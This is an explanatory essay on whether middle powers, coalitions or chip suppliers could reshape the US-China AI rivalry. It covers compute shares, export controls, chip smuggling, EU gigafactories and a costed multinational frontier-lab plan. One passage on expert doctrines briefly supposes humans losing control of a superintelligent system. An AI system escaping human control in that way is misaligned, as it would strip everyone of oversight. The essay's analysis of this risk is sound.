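# Whether a Third Actor Could Reshape the US-China AI Rivalry

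## The US-China AI race and what it would mean to reshape it

The US-China AI race is the contest between the two countries, and between companies based in them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and turn it into economic and military strength. It centres on frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba trail them by some months. In an interview published by Homeland Security Newswire as *Who’ll Win AI Race?*, the economist Jason Furman counts two major players and says Europe has an acceptable frontier model but is not a contender.

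A third actor is any state, coalition, firm or investor that acts in the race with aims of its own, apart from the US and Chinese governments. Many have a stake in the race but no obvious role in it. Some are middle powers, states with substantial economic or technical weight, such as Japan, France, India and South Korea. Others make an essential component, own data centres or have the money to pay for them. Whether any of them could change who leads, how the race runs or how it ends depends first on what the United States and China are competing for and how much of it they already hold.

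### What the two sides compete over

Most of the friction concerns compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips from the American company Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's total, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or services to foreigners. Some Chinese developers still gain access to these chips. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes prosecutions over smuggled Nvidia servers and a bill in Congress aimed at Chinese developers' renting of chips in other countries. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched the best American ones, a White House official accused the company of obtaining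 Nvidia chips illegally and accessing them remotely through Thailand. China's government disputes this.

The US government also accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a cheaper model to copy the reasoning and behaviour of a more capable one. The Chinese government calls the accusation unfounded. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. These models give countries with no frontier developer a way to get fairly good AI without buying access from an American company.

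Much of the rest involves robots and weapons. The United States restricts imports of Chinese humanoid robots. China controls roughly 80 percent of several layers of the hardware supply chain for humanoid robots, and has restricted exports of the magnets used in them. The chip controls are partly intended to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military.

It is much less clear what the winner would get. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", which is true only on some views of the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. On the dominance view, the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, gains overwhelming power over everyone else. A small lead would be enough, because AI would by then be doing the AI research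 and the lead would keep growing. On the extinction view, humans lose control of such a system whoever builds it. On the replacement view, AI automates a great deal of work and speeds up science without overturning the balance between states. Furman is closest to the replacement view. He sees no finish line and compares frontier models to ever-faster cars. Top speed matters to racing drivers, just as the best models matter for cybersecurity and some research, but most people can do without either.

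### Who holds the chips and the money

Most public figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit reflects rated speed, which can differ from speed in practice.

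Epoch AI has published three counts of AI chips, which give different shares. The newest, from October 2026, appears in *Geopolitics of AI* and uses customs and production records to estimate where chips have ended up. An older count adds up known chip clusters by host country. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them, wherever those companies run them. The website *US vs China* compares private investment, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares expected spending on AI infrastructure.

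| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, by where chips ended up | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Known chip clusters, by host country | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Leading AI chips, by owner | end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Private AI investment | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | *US vs China* |
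| AI infrastructure spending | 2025 | over $300 billion | nearly $100 billion | Abecassis and colleagues |

The drop from 15 to 10 percent is not good evidence that China's share fell. The cluster count covered only about 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, and the two methods measure different things. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch's data, treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

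The largest known omission from the 5 percent figure is smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made one estimate from indictments and press reports about chips that disappeared on their way to a buyer, and another from the number of sellers in China's grey market and the volumes they handle. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling is discovered. With a world stock of around 20 million H100-equivalents, the central estimate would raise China's share to 8 or 9 percent, and the top of the range would raise it to about 13 percent. Either increase is large for China but would leave the United States far ahead. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally permit, would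 add to these shares.

The American figures have a different problem because they depend on how data centres abroad are counted. A large American data centre in the Gulf adds to the US total when data centres are counted by owner, and to the host country's total when they are counted by location. Neither count shows who could switch it off in a crisis.

Ownership is also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI finds that five hyperscalers, the companies that own very large cloud data centres, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's compute, several times as much as all Chinese companies together. However, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)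 estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months, so a newcomer with a constant budget would soon hold a shrinking share.

The two money rows in the table differ widely, at 23 to 1 and about 3 to 1, because they measure different things. Private investment excludes Chinese state money by definition, and that money is hard to total because it flows through state funds, local governments and banks. It also generally excludes what big companies spend out of their own profits, which funds most American data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Hyperscalers have been raising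 their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI, and their guidance pointed to similar growth in 2026. That spending includes construction abroad and some projects unrelated to AI. For AI alone, Epoch AI expected worldwide spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1 percent of the world's economic output.

### How far the race is bipolar

Writers on AI often call this distribution bipolar, a term that owes its standing to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) classified international systems by their number of great powers. In a bipolar system, two states far outweigh all others in power. Waltz ranked states on their combined capabilities: population and territory, resources, economic and military strength, political stability and competence. He argued that two such powers balance each other mainly by building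 up their own strength, so it matters little to either when a third state leaves its side. China's break with the Soviet Union and France's exit from NATO's military command, for example, did not upset the Cold War balance.

If AI were bipolar in that full sense, third actors could do very little. AI does fit part of that description. Using Epoch's database of notable models up to August 2026, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

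Other parts of Waltz's theory fit the AI race badly. AI is a single capability, and Waltz thought that excelling in one was not enough to make a great power. The two countries are also far from equal in compute. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one. It adds that China could power far more chips if it had them, because it has built nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. Private companies own most of the American chips, whereas the actors in Waltz's theory are states.

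The Cold War comparison fits worst in the supply chain. Neither superpower relied on a third country for the core of its arsenal, but today one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. This makes chip manufacturing a chokepoint, a step controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. China's own chipmaking also depends on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028. Waltz's inference that outsiders hardly matter assumes that the two leading powers can replace what an outsider withdraws, and in AI hardware they cannot do that quickly.

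### Whether there is a two-state race at all

Given these numbers, one could fairly object that the race is mainly between American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists the five developers it believes had the most compute in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. All are American, partly because Epoch has so far covered only US-based developers. Still, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while all of China had legally bought or produced roughly 1.2 million.

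Critics add that American companies persuaded Washington to see AI as a race between two countries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most cognitive work) and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. China's most comprehensive national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing has also made no concerted move to gather the country's compute in one place, which a state-led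 sprint to AGI would require.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of a race. Its example is the H800, a chip Nvidia built with reduced specifications so that it could sell to China under US export controls. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s and did well. A US House committee took this as evidence that the controls were leaking, while Chinese state media took it as evidence that the blockade had failed.

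A rivalry that starts as a pitch can become real once two governments act on it. The United States now has export controls, and China has restrictions on magnets. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed on their own channel for AI safety. Späth (2026) goes further in *The Great AI Game* and argues that the United States and China really are in a race that the first to finish wins, while every other state is in a different contest, where it can get sufficient AI without building frontier models.

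China's stated plans are good evidence of its present aims but weaker evidence of what it will pursue later. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than US labs. If that is right, China's modest aims partly reflect the export controls and could become more ambitious if its labs get more chips. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they worry that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

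The US and Chinese governments therefore do seem to behave as if they are in a race, but the claim that they are racing towards the same goal looks weak. If competition among American companies sets much of the pace, calming Washington's fears about China would slow AI development less than one might hope, and a third actor that can influence those companies may matter more than a mid-sized state.

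### Four ways to reshape it

People who say that someone else could reshape the race tend to mean one of four things:

- Become a third competitor at the frontier. A coalition that trained a model as good as the best American one, and kept up afterwards, would do this. A respectable national model well behind the leaders would not.
- Shift the balance between the two. Here the actor builds no frontier model but supplies or withholds something (chips, memory, electricity, money) that moves one side relative to the other.
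- Change the terms of the race: who gets access to the models, which rules developers follow, or how fast they go.
- Stop the race, whether through an agreement that both governments keep or by making it impossible to continue.

Any third actor reshapes the race if the outcome, or the way the two sides conduct it, would be different without that actor. A would-be competitor meets this test if the two leaders would have to take its models into account. For a supplier, the test depends on how soon someone else would replace it. Thailand may have hosted chips for Moonshot AI, but if a neighbour would have rented out the same chips a month later, Thailand made little difference. TSMC is far harder to replace, but a company that only follows its government's export rules has no aims of its own, so the influence belongs to the government.

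Joining a camp does not by itself pass the test either. A state can join Pax Silica, the US-led group securing AI supply chains, or the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, without much changing either camp's strength.

Changes in the terms of the race are the hardest to judge because they depend on what everyone else does next. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, vowed to slow the company's work on its most advanced models to better understand the risks, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI and other US competitors pledged similar measures. Trump dismissed the warnings behind the move as a hoax, and Beijing called them fearmongering. If the other American labs also hold back, Anthropic will have changed the pace of the whole race, but if they or the Chinese labs use the time to catch up, it will have changed mainly its own position.

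## The view that other countries can adapt but not reshape the race

Many analysts expect AI to remain a contest between two countries however hard others try. They argue that nobody outside the United States and China is spending enough to train a leading model. The leaders earn revenue from their models and spend it on better ones, which widens the gap and leaves everyone else as customers with little say over the technology.

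In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) state this view about as strongly as anyone. They write that the United States and China will control the future of AI, and that the two countries hold 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of its top machine-learning researchers. Their share of computing power is lower in Epoch AI's newest count, at about 82 percent, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

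### Why the gap might keep growing

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that every country outside the United States and China is already outmatched on the main inputs to AI, which are capital, energy, chips and talent. American companies are still adding clusters far larger than the ones that produced their current lead, while the most ambitious projects elsewhere promise to reach the American capacity of a year earlier. Some governments hope for a new method that needs much less compute. Leicht doubts that this will help, because having more compute also makes it easier to find such methods, and the big labs have repeatedly introduced them while keeping their lead.

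AI talent tends to move to where the money is. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) gives the example of DeepMind, which grew out of Britain's research system. Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million, and a steady stream of AI specialists then left Britain for the United States.

A stronger claim is that the gap reinforces itself. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe a loop in which compute lets a company train better models, which bring in users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. They see a milder version of this loop in the internet economy, and think Europe's failure to profit from it explains much of the continent's relative decline.

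Leicht expects a country that aims lower and follows the leaders at a distance to lose more and more money if following costs a stable fraction of what the leaders spend but most of the revenue goes to the best models. Cheap Chinese open-weight models make this worse because, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out, they weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

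China is a difficult case for this argument. Its developers have perhaps a tenth of the world's compute but trail the best American models by months, a smaller gap than a strict version of the loop would predict. Distillation, a huge home market and a large number of researchers may explain this, and few middle powers have the last two. Still, China's progress suggests that the loop slows countries that are behind but doesn't stop them from competing.

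Relying on imported AI is riskier than relying on most other imports because nobody can stockpile it. Each query needs a working data centre, usually one that an American company controls. Leicht worries that a supplier could raise its prices or hold back the full version of a model, that it could ration capacity when it wants the chips for something else, or that its government could cut a country off altogether, as the US government briefly did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Access was already a concern in Singapore, where a senior minister of state told parliament in May that the government had no direct access to Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, and that Singaporeans should not assume early access to every new model, according to ORF Middle East.

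### What its holders advise instead

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, conclude that middle powers should compete at using frontier AI and that they could even lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, a government would have to work out how to guarantee access, how to reform the public sector, which bottleneck in the AI economy to occupy, and how to support citizens when income moves from domestic wages to foreign capital.

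To secure access, Leicht recommends national framework agreements with several developers, in addition to the subscriptions that companies and consumers already buy. The contracts would let users switch models and spread the computing work across data centres in different places, with some high-security capacity at home for national security. Leicht would keep a weaker developer such as Mistral as a shared European fallback, but warns governments against forcing businesses to use its models. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion will be tempted to wait year after year for results until it is too late to change course.

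This advice suits American sellers. Leicht wrote it as the counterpart to a report on how the United States could export AI to its allies, and openly prefers America to China as the supplier. The advice could still be right, but the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, which Leicht considers closest to the model, has stalled. Winter-Levy and Leicht mention reports that Washington suspended a technology deal with Britain over food safety standards.

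Chatham House, a London think tank, offers a wider menu:

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Dominates one segment of the AI supply chain | Netherlands | Guessing early which segment will matter |
| Align | Commits to one superpower's technology in return for access | United Arab Emirates | Little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change |
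| Share | Pools investment, rules and bargaining with other states | European Union | Members must trust each other and enforce discipline |
| Hedge | Mixes foreign suppliers and builds its own systems where independence is essential | Japan, Singapore | Complex procurement, and suspicion from every side |

A government could succeed at pooling resources, specialising or aligning with a leading power without changing who leads. Chatham House values pooling mainly as a defence, because it makes a single member harder to isolate or coerce. It does not think the EU will become a frontier leader. It advises countries that specialise to trade their strength for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. Alignment may strengthen the side that is already ahead. The UAE got access to advanced models and a very large data centre, and in return its investments help reinforce US dominance.

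Brookings proposes a more collective effort called modular sovereignty. Countries would pool the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, computing clusters and testing, and keep national control of the applications. They would concentrate on robotics and industrial AI for places like hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a regulator may reject a Chinese controller however cheap it is. Governments would create the market by committing part of their purchasing to these products. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, 200 times the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI data centres.

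Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but acknowledges that the most plausible European and national instruments could provide only tens of billions. Even the full sum would not match the United States or China. The goal is enough capacity and choice to keep dependence from becoming subordination.

Forethought, a research group, comes closest to asking for a change in the race itself. It proposes that middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to ensure that an American or Chinese superintelligence would refuse to help disempower them. The purpose is still protection, but this limit would also change the value of winning the race.

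### How the national programmes measure up

The EU's AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI, are a good test of the claim about money. In February 2025 the EU announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The tender that opened on 30 July 2026 covers up to seven sites. It offers up to €10 billion of public money, about half from the EU and half from member states, and organisers hope for at least €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion is about 5 percent of what five American companies may spend in 2026 alone.

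Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for its construction. The EU's purchases can equal at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and member states must at least match them. Only €1 billion of EU money is committed so far, and another €4 billion depends on the budget after 2027. Private investors therefore have to build first, relying partly on a budget that has not been agreed.

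Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. If each chip were as fast as Google's TPUv7, 600,000 would equal about 1.4 million H100s, less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. The sites will probably have faster chips, but Brookings does not expect the first to operate until around mid-2028, when the leaders will have faster chips too.

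The deadlines also keep moving back. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the organisers had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence by itself, since bidders have little reason to submit three weeks early. EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU supercomputing body that runs the tender, then gave the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures. It kept the large sites' deadline at 3 December, although El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives it as 30 December. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, calls the delay very regrettable and hopes projects can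 start within a year.

Virkkunen says the Commission expected four or five participants and received 77 proposals. But bidders now doubt there is enough demand. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews in which industry experts said that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender requires an even split between training models and running them, while the experts put current demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent running. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

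This is roughly what the self-reinforcing gap would look like. Europe has few developers large enough to fill a leading data centre, so investors hesitate to build one. The tender lets American hyperscalers act as anchor customers, which would help fill the sites but do less for European independence. The hardware will also be largely American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders obtain it.

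However, Europe could spend much more than it has chosen to spend on the gigafactories. By Brookings' figures, the $700 billion that the five American companies may spend equals about 4 percent of the EU's annual output. Raising anything like that would be very hard, but Brookings considers the obstacles political and legal, because changes to the EU's long-term budget need every member state's consent. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, puts the investment needed for "tech sovereignty" at €500 billion or more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The scale argument is therefore much stronger as a forecast of what governments will spend than as a claim about what they can afford.

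Japan's Noetra is smaller and has a narrower purpose. It is developing models for robots and other machines that work in the physical world, with research partners including Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. Japan's industrial technology agency selected it, and 44 companies and organisations have invested. Its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips is roughly a quarter of the minimum for one large European site, and relying on Nvidia leaves it exposed to US export rules. Noetra plans to have a model that handles many kinds of data by around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model by around 2030. If all this succeeds, Japan would have strong models for its factories, but probably not a rival to OpenAI.

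South Korea is better evidence against a strict reading of the scale argument. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project gives public support to competing domestic consortia. The science ministry reports that South Korea produced eight of the notable models Epoch AI listed for 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Epoch has added four South Korean models from the first half of 2026. These are high numbers for a country with far fewer resources. But notable models are not necessarily leading ones, and Brookings judges that the Korean models are not as good as the best. South Korea also depends on American processors, although American companies depend on its memory chips.

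### Whether influence depends on size

Countries too small to reshape the race alone could act together, as Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to do in January 2026. Nine months later, Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* described the response as patchy, partly because the countries have so little in common. The columnist Gideon Rachman also expressed doubts in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), written in November after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. He argued that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that US and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If so, middle powers would be trying to build a common AI policy from a weak position.

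The main reply is that a country's influence need not be proportional to its size. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States could not quickly build its own. This gives the Netherlands influence even though it will never spend $700 billion on data centres. Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that leverage at such chokepoints is valuable in almost every technological future, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers' standing.

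Influence could also come from trust. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that technically capable states could act as brokers when the two great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises.

People who make this reply can accept that nobody else will match the leaders' spending, and even that the gap reinforces itself. They reject the premise that a country unable to build leading models can only be a customer. The view depends heavily on that premise, because high costs and a widening gap rule out only a third competitor at the frontier and don't directly prevent a country from withholding an essential part or changing the rules that developers follow.

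Winter-Levy and Leicht also use ASML as an example of leverage, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They want middle powers to use such leverage to secure access and a place in the AI economy, but warn that much of it depends on assets these countries have not yet secured and could easily squander. Brookings advises against using supply-chain positions to apply pressure at all, warning that this could provoke a confrontation. A government that uses its chokepoint to get guaranteed access to American models becomes safer but leaves the race much as it was. Whether it could demand more depends mainly on how long the United States or China could manage without what it sells.

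## The view that a coalition could build its own leading AI models

Frontier AI costs too much for almost any country outside the United States and China to develop alone, but a group of countries could share the cost. Abecassis and colleagues made the fullest case for this in November 2025. Their lead drafter, Charles Martinet, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the 28 co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. They write about "AI bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and computing infrastructure but too little of each to sustain a frontier programme.

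Proponents of this view argue that a country without its own leading AI models must either rely on a foreign supplier that can cut it off or use AI sparingly and fall behind. They propose a multinational partnership that would train its own frontier models and guarantee its members access to them.

### Why sharing the cost could work

The case for pooling rests on the difference between training a model and running it (inference). Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post from the same group on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies.

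Suppose ten countries share a training run that costs $6.6 billion, which is what Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading model in 2028. Each pays $660 million on average and gets the whole model, because copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Each also pays for the inference it uses, which it can run in its own data centres. A country that trained a similar model alone would pay the full $6.6 billion plus the same running costs. Pooling doesn't make the model cheaper to build, but it saves the countries from paying for ten similar ones.

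The group also thinks enough skilled researchers are available. Of the 100 most-cited people who list machine learning as a field on Google Scholar, it counts 87 who come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That would include someone who left France as a student and has worked in California ever since. Citations also reflect only published work, and the leading labs keep much of what they know about training frontier models secret. So the count is good evidence that many top researchers have ties to bridge powers, but little evidence of how many would move. Abecassis and colleagues think that high salaries, enough compute and a commitment to responsible development could bring many of them home.

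Data matters less, because most of what developers train on is already public. Members would mainly share the cost of cleaning data and having experts label it, and some companies might license private data to the partnership. Governments that want to keep sensitive data in the country could use federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) reports two trials that coordinated training across four sites. In one of them, India's government-backed BharatGen trained a model jointly with Monash University in Australia while each kept its data at home. These were proofs of concept, far from a frontier training run, and Abecassis and colleagues accept that compute in one place will keep some advantage.

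### How the proposals differ

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining existing labs in a Public AI Company, including national champions such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere and public labs such as Japan's RIKEN. The company would be modelled on Airbus, which European governments created to compete with American aircraft makers. It would train base models and sell them through one interface. A national company in each country would adapt the models to local languages and run them, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes.

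Tan and colleagues propose starting small, with ten people from two labs spending three months and about $150,000 of computing time on a product built from existing open models. They say a $2 billion frontier model should come later, because existing open models are good enough and the public labs lack users. They also want milestones and a planned shutdown if the company fails to deliver.

*Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations think tank, proposes a looser arrangement in which the EU would lead joint research into other routes to advanced AI, such as systems for robots. Partner countries would pay for access to the EU's gigafactories and open their own computing facilities in return. The club would also offer its AI to countries in the global south, which now mostly choose between American and Chinese systems. It would put off common regulation because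 most middle powers currently care more about innovation.

Abecassis and colleagues want a more centralised partnership than the club, with a few core facilities and managers who can act without waiting for every member to agree. It would fund many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs. They argue that even if the partnership failed to reach the frontier, it would bring researchers home and leave behind useful data and infrastructure. But they concede that only models able to compete at the frontier would make members less vulnerable.

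Anton Leicht bases a plan on that last point in *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the US government had used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Leicht argues that if Washington withholds the best AI from its allies, they need a frontier model of their own, and a slightly worse one won't do. If Washington doesn't withhold it, they can import it. In either case, Leicht thinks they shouldn't fund a cheaper project that ends up somewhat behind.

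### What Leicht's project would cost

Leicht puts the price at about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts |
| Interim compute | $25 billion | Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new sites open |
| Company buyouts | $25 billion | About half of the existing AI sector in member countries |
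| Staff | $65 billion | Founders, senior researchers, about 3,000 other staff, and the shares they give up by leaving American labs |
| Energy | $13 billion | $3 billion for running costs and $10 billion for grids and power plants |
| Coding agents | $3 billion | Foreign AI systems that write software, for the first 18 months |
| Political compensation | $80 billion | Payments to households, industries and regions that the project affects |
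| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** | |

The items add up to roughly the headline figure, which comes to about $125 billion a year. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion in 2026, so the coalition would need less than a fifth of that. A coalition of rich countries could afford this. Leicht compares the total with special debt packages that countries such as Germany have taken on before.

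The chip estimate matters most of the individual numbers, and Leicht warns that it might be off by a lot. It is based on the assumption that the project would need about as much compute as one major American lab has scheduled, because the project would serve fewer users but might do more research. A 30 percent error in this estimate would change the total by $80 to $90 billion, at least as much as the entire political budget.

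The $80 billion political budget is the least supported figure. Leicht doesn't calculate it, but only compares it with the hundreds of billions that governments spent during Covid and the energy crisis. The staff budget is also rough. Paying 150 senior researchers $5 to $8 million a year costs $3 to $5 billion over four years, but Leicht allows $10 billion. The $40 billion for the other 3,000 staff is over $3 million per person per year, because Leicht reasons that the project must pay in cash what American labs pay in shares. The $3 billion energy budget looks too low, since it buys 5 gigawatts for only about a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. Correcting that would add a few billion dollars, which is small relative to the total budget.

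The budget covers only four years, but frontier models will keep improving after that, so members would have to keep paying or find customers. The budget also assumes that the project starts promptly. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht estimated that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be harder to buy and American labs would be further ahead. Six months have passed since the essay, so by that estimate the project would now cost at least $600 billion.

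### Who would join, own and run it

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would add a great deal, particularly researchers and a place in the chip supply chain, but their governments still have good enough relations with Washington that they probably wouldn't commit at first. They could join later at a higher price. Countries outside the inner group could pay for guaranteed access, with priority just below the members' and without full voting rights.

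Member governments would pay most of the early cost and own the lab in return. If it succeeded, they could sell part of it to private investors. They could not withdraw their money early, which is meant to stop them from leaving when Washington offers them a better deal individually.

The lab would look like an American one, with a handful of founders with proven research judgement and wide freedom to hire and spend. Each government would appoint a senior "czar", with a small expert staff, to handle all dealings with the lab. The czar would keep ministries out of the research and warn the lab when it approaches a political limit.

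Leicht proposes that a new lab absorb the useful teams from companies like Mistral and Cohere but discard their structures and brands, because top researchers think these companies have failed to reach the frontier. Tan and colleagues would instead build on the existing companies. Leicht is probably right if the aim is to recruit from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the existing companies already have customers and working teams, which a new lab would take time to acquire.

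Leicht expects a first rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first clusters starting up. A frontier model might follow about two years after launch if things go well.

That schedule is tight. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the early work on land and planning permission. A German site approved on launch day would open well after the first frontier model was due. Leicht would put early sites in countries that build faster, and points out that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

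Until those sites open, the project would depend on the $25 billion for interim compute. Anthropic pays xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster. At that price, the money would last 20 months, if a similar cluster were available to rent. Pooling Europe's existing compute wouldn't help much. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

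### Where the plan is most likely to break

Almost all the chips would have to come from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this only in their notes, where they say their plan assumes continued access to American processors. Leicht treats this dependence as the hardest part of getting compute. The US government already has the legal authority to block the sales, and American buyers would readily take the chips instead.

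A US ban on chip sales would be less likely to create a rival chip industry in Europe than in China, so the US government may not be as relaxed about Europe as one might expect. Officials who favour selling chips to China worry that a ban would push Chinese companies to make their own, but Europe has no comparable industry ready to fill the gap. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which wants more customers, would lobby for the project, that Americans would not take it seriously enough to stop it, and that the coalition could threaten to hold back supplies the American chip industry needs. But Americans would take the project more seriously as soon as it began to work, so their doubts are an odd thing to rely on.

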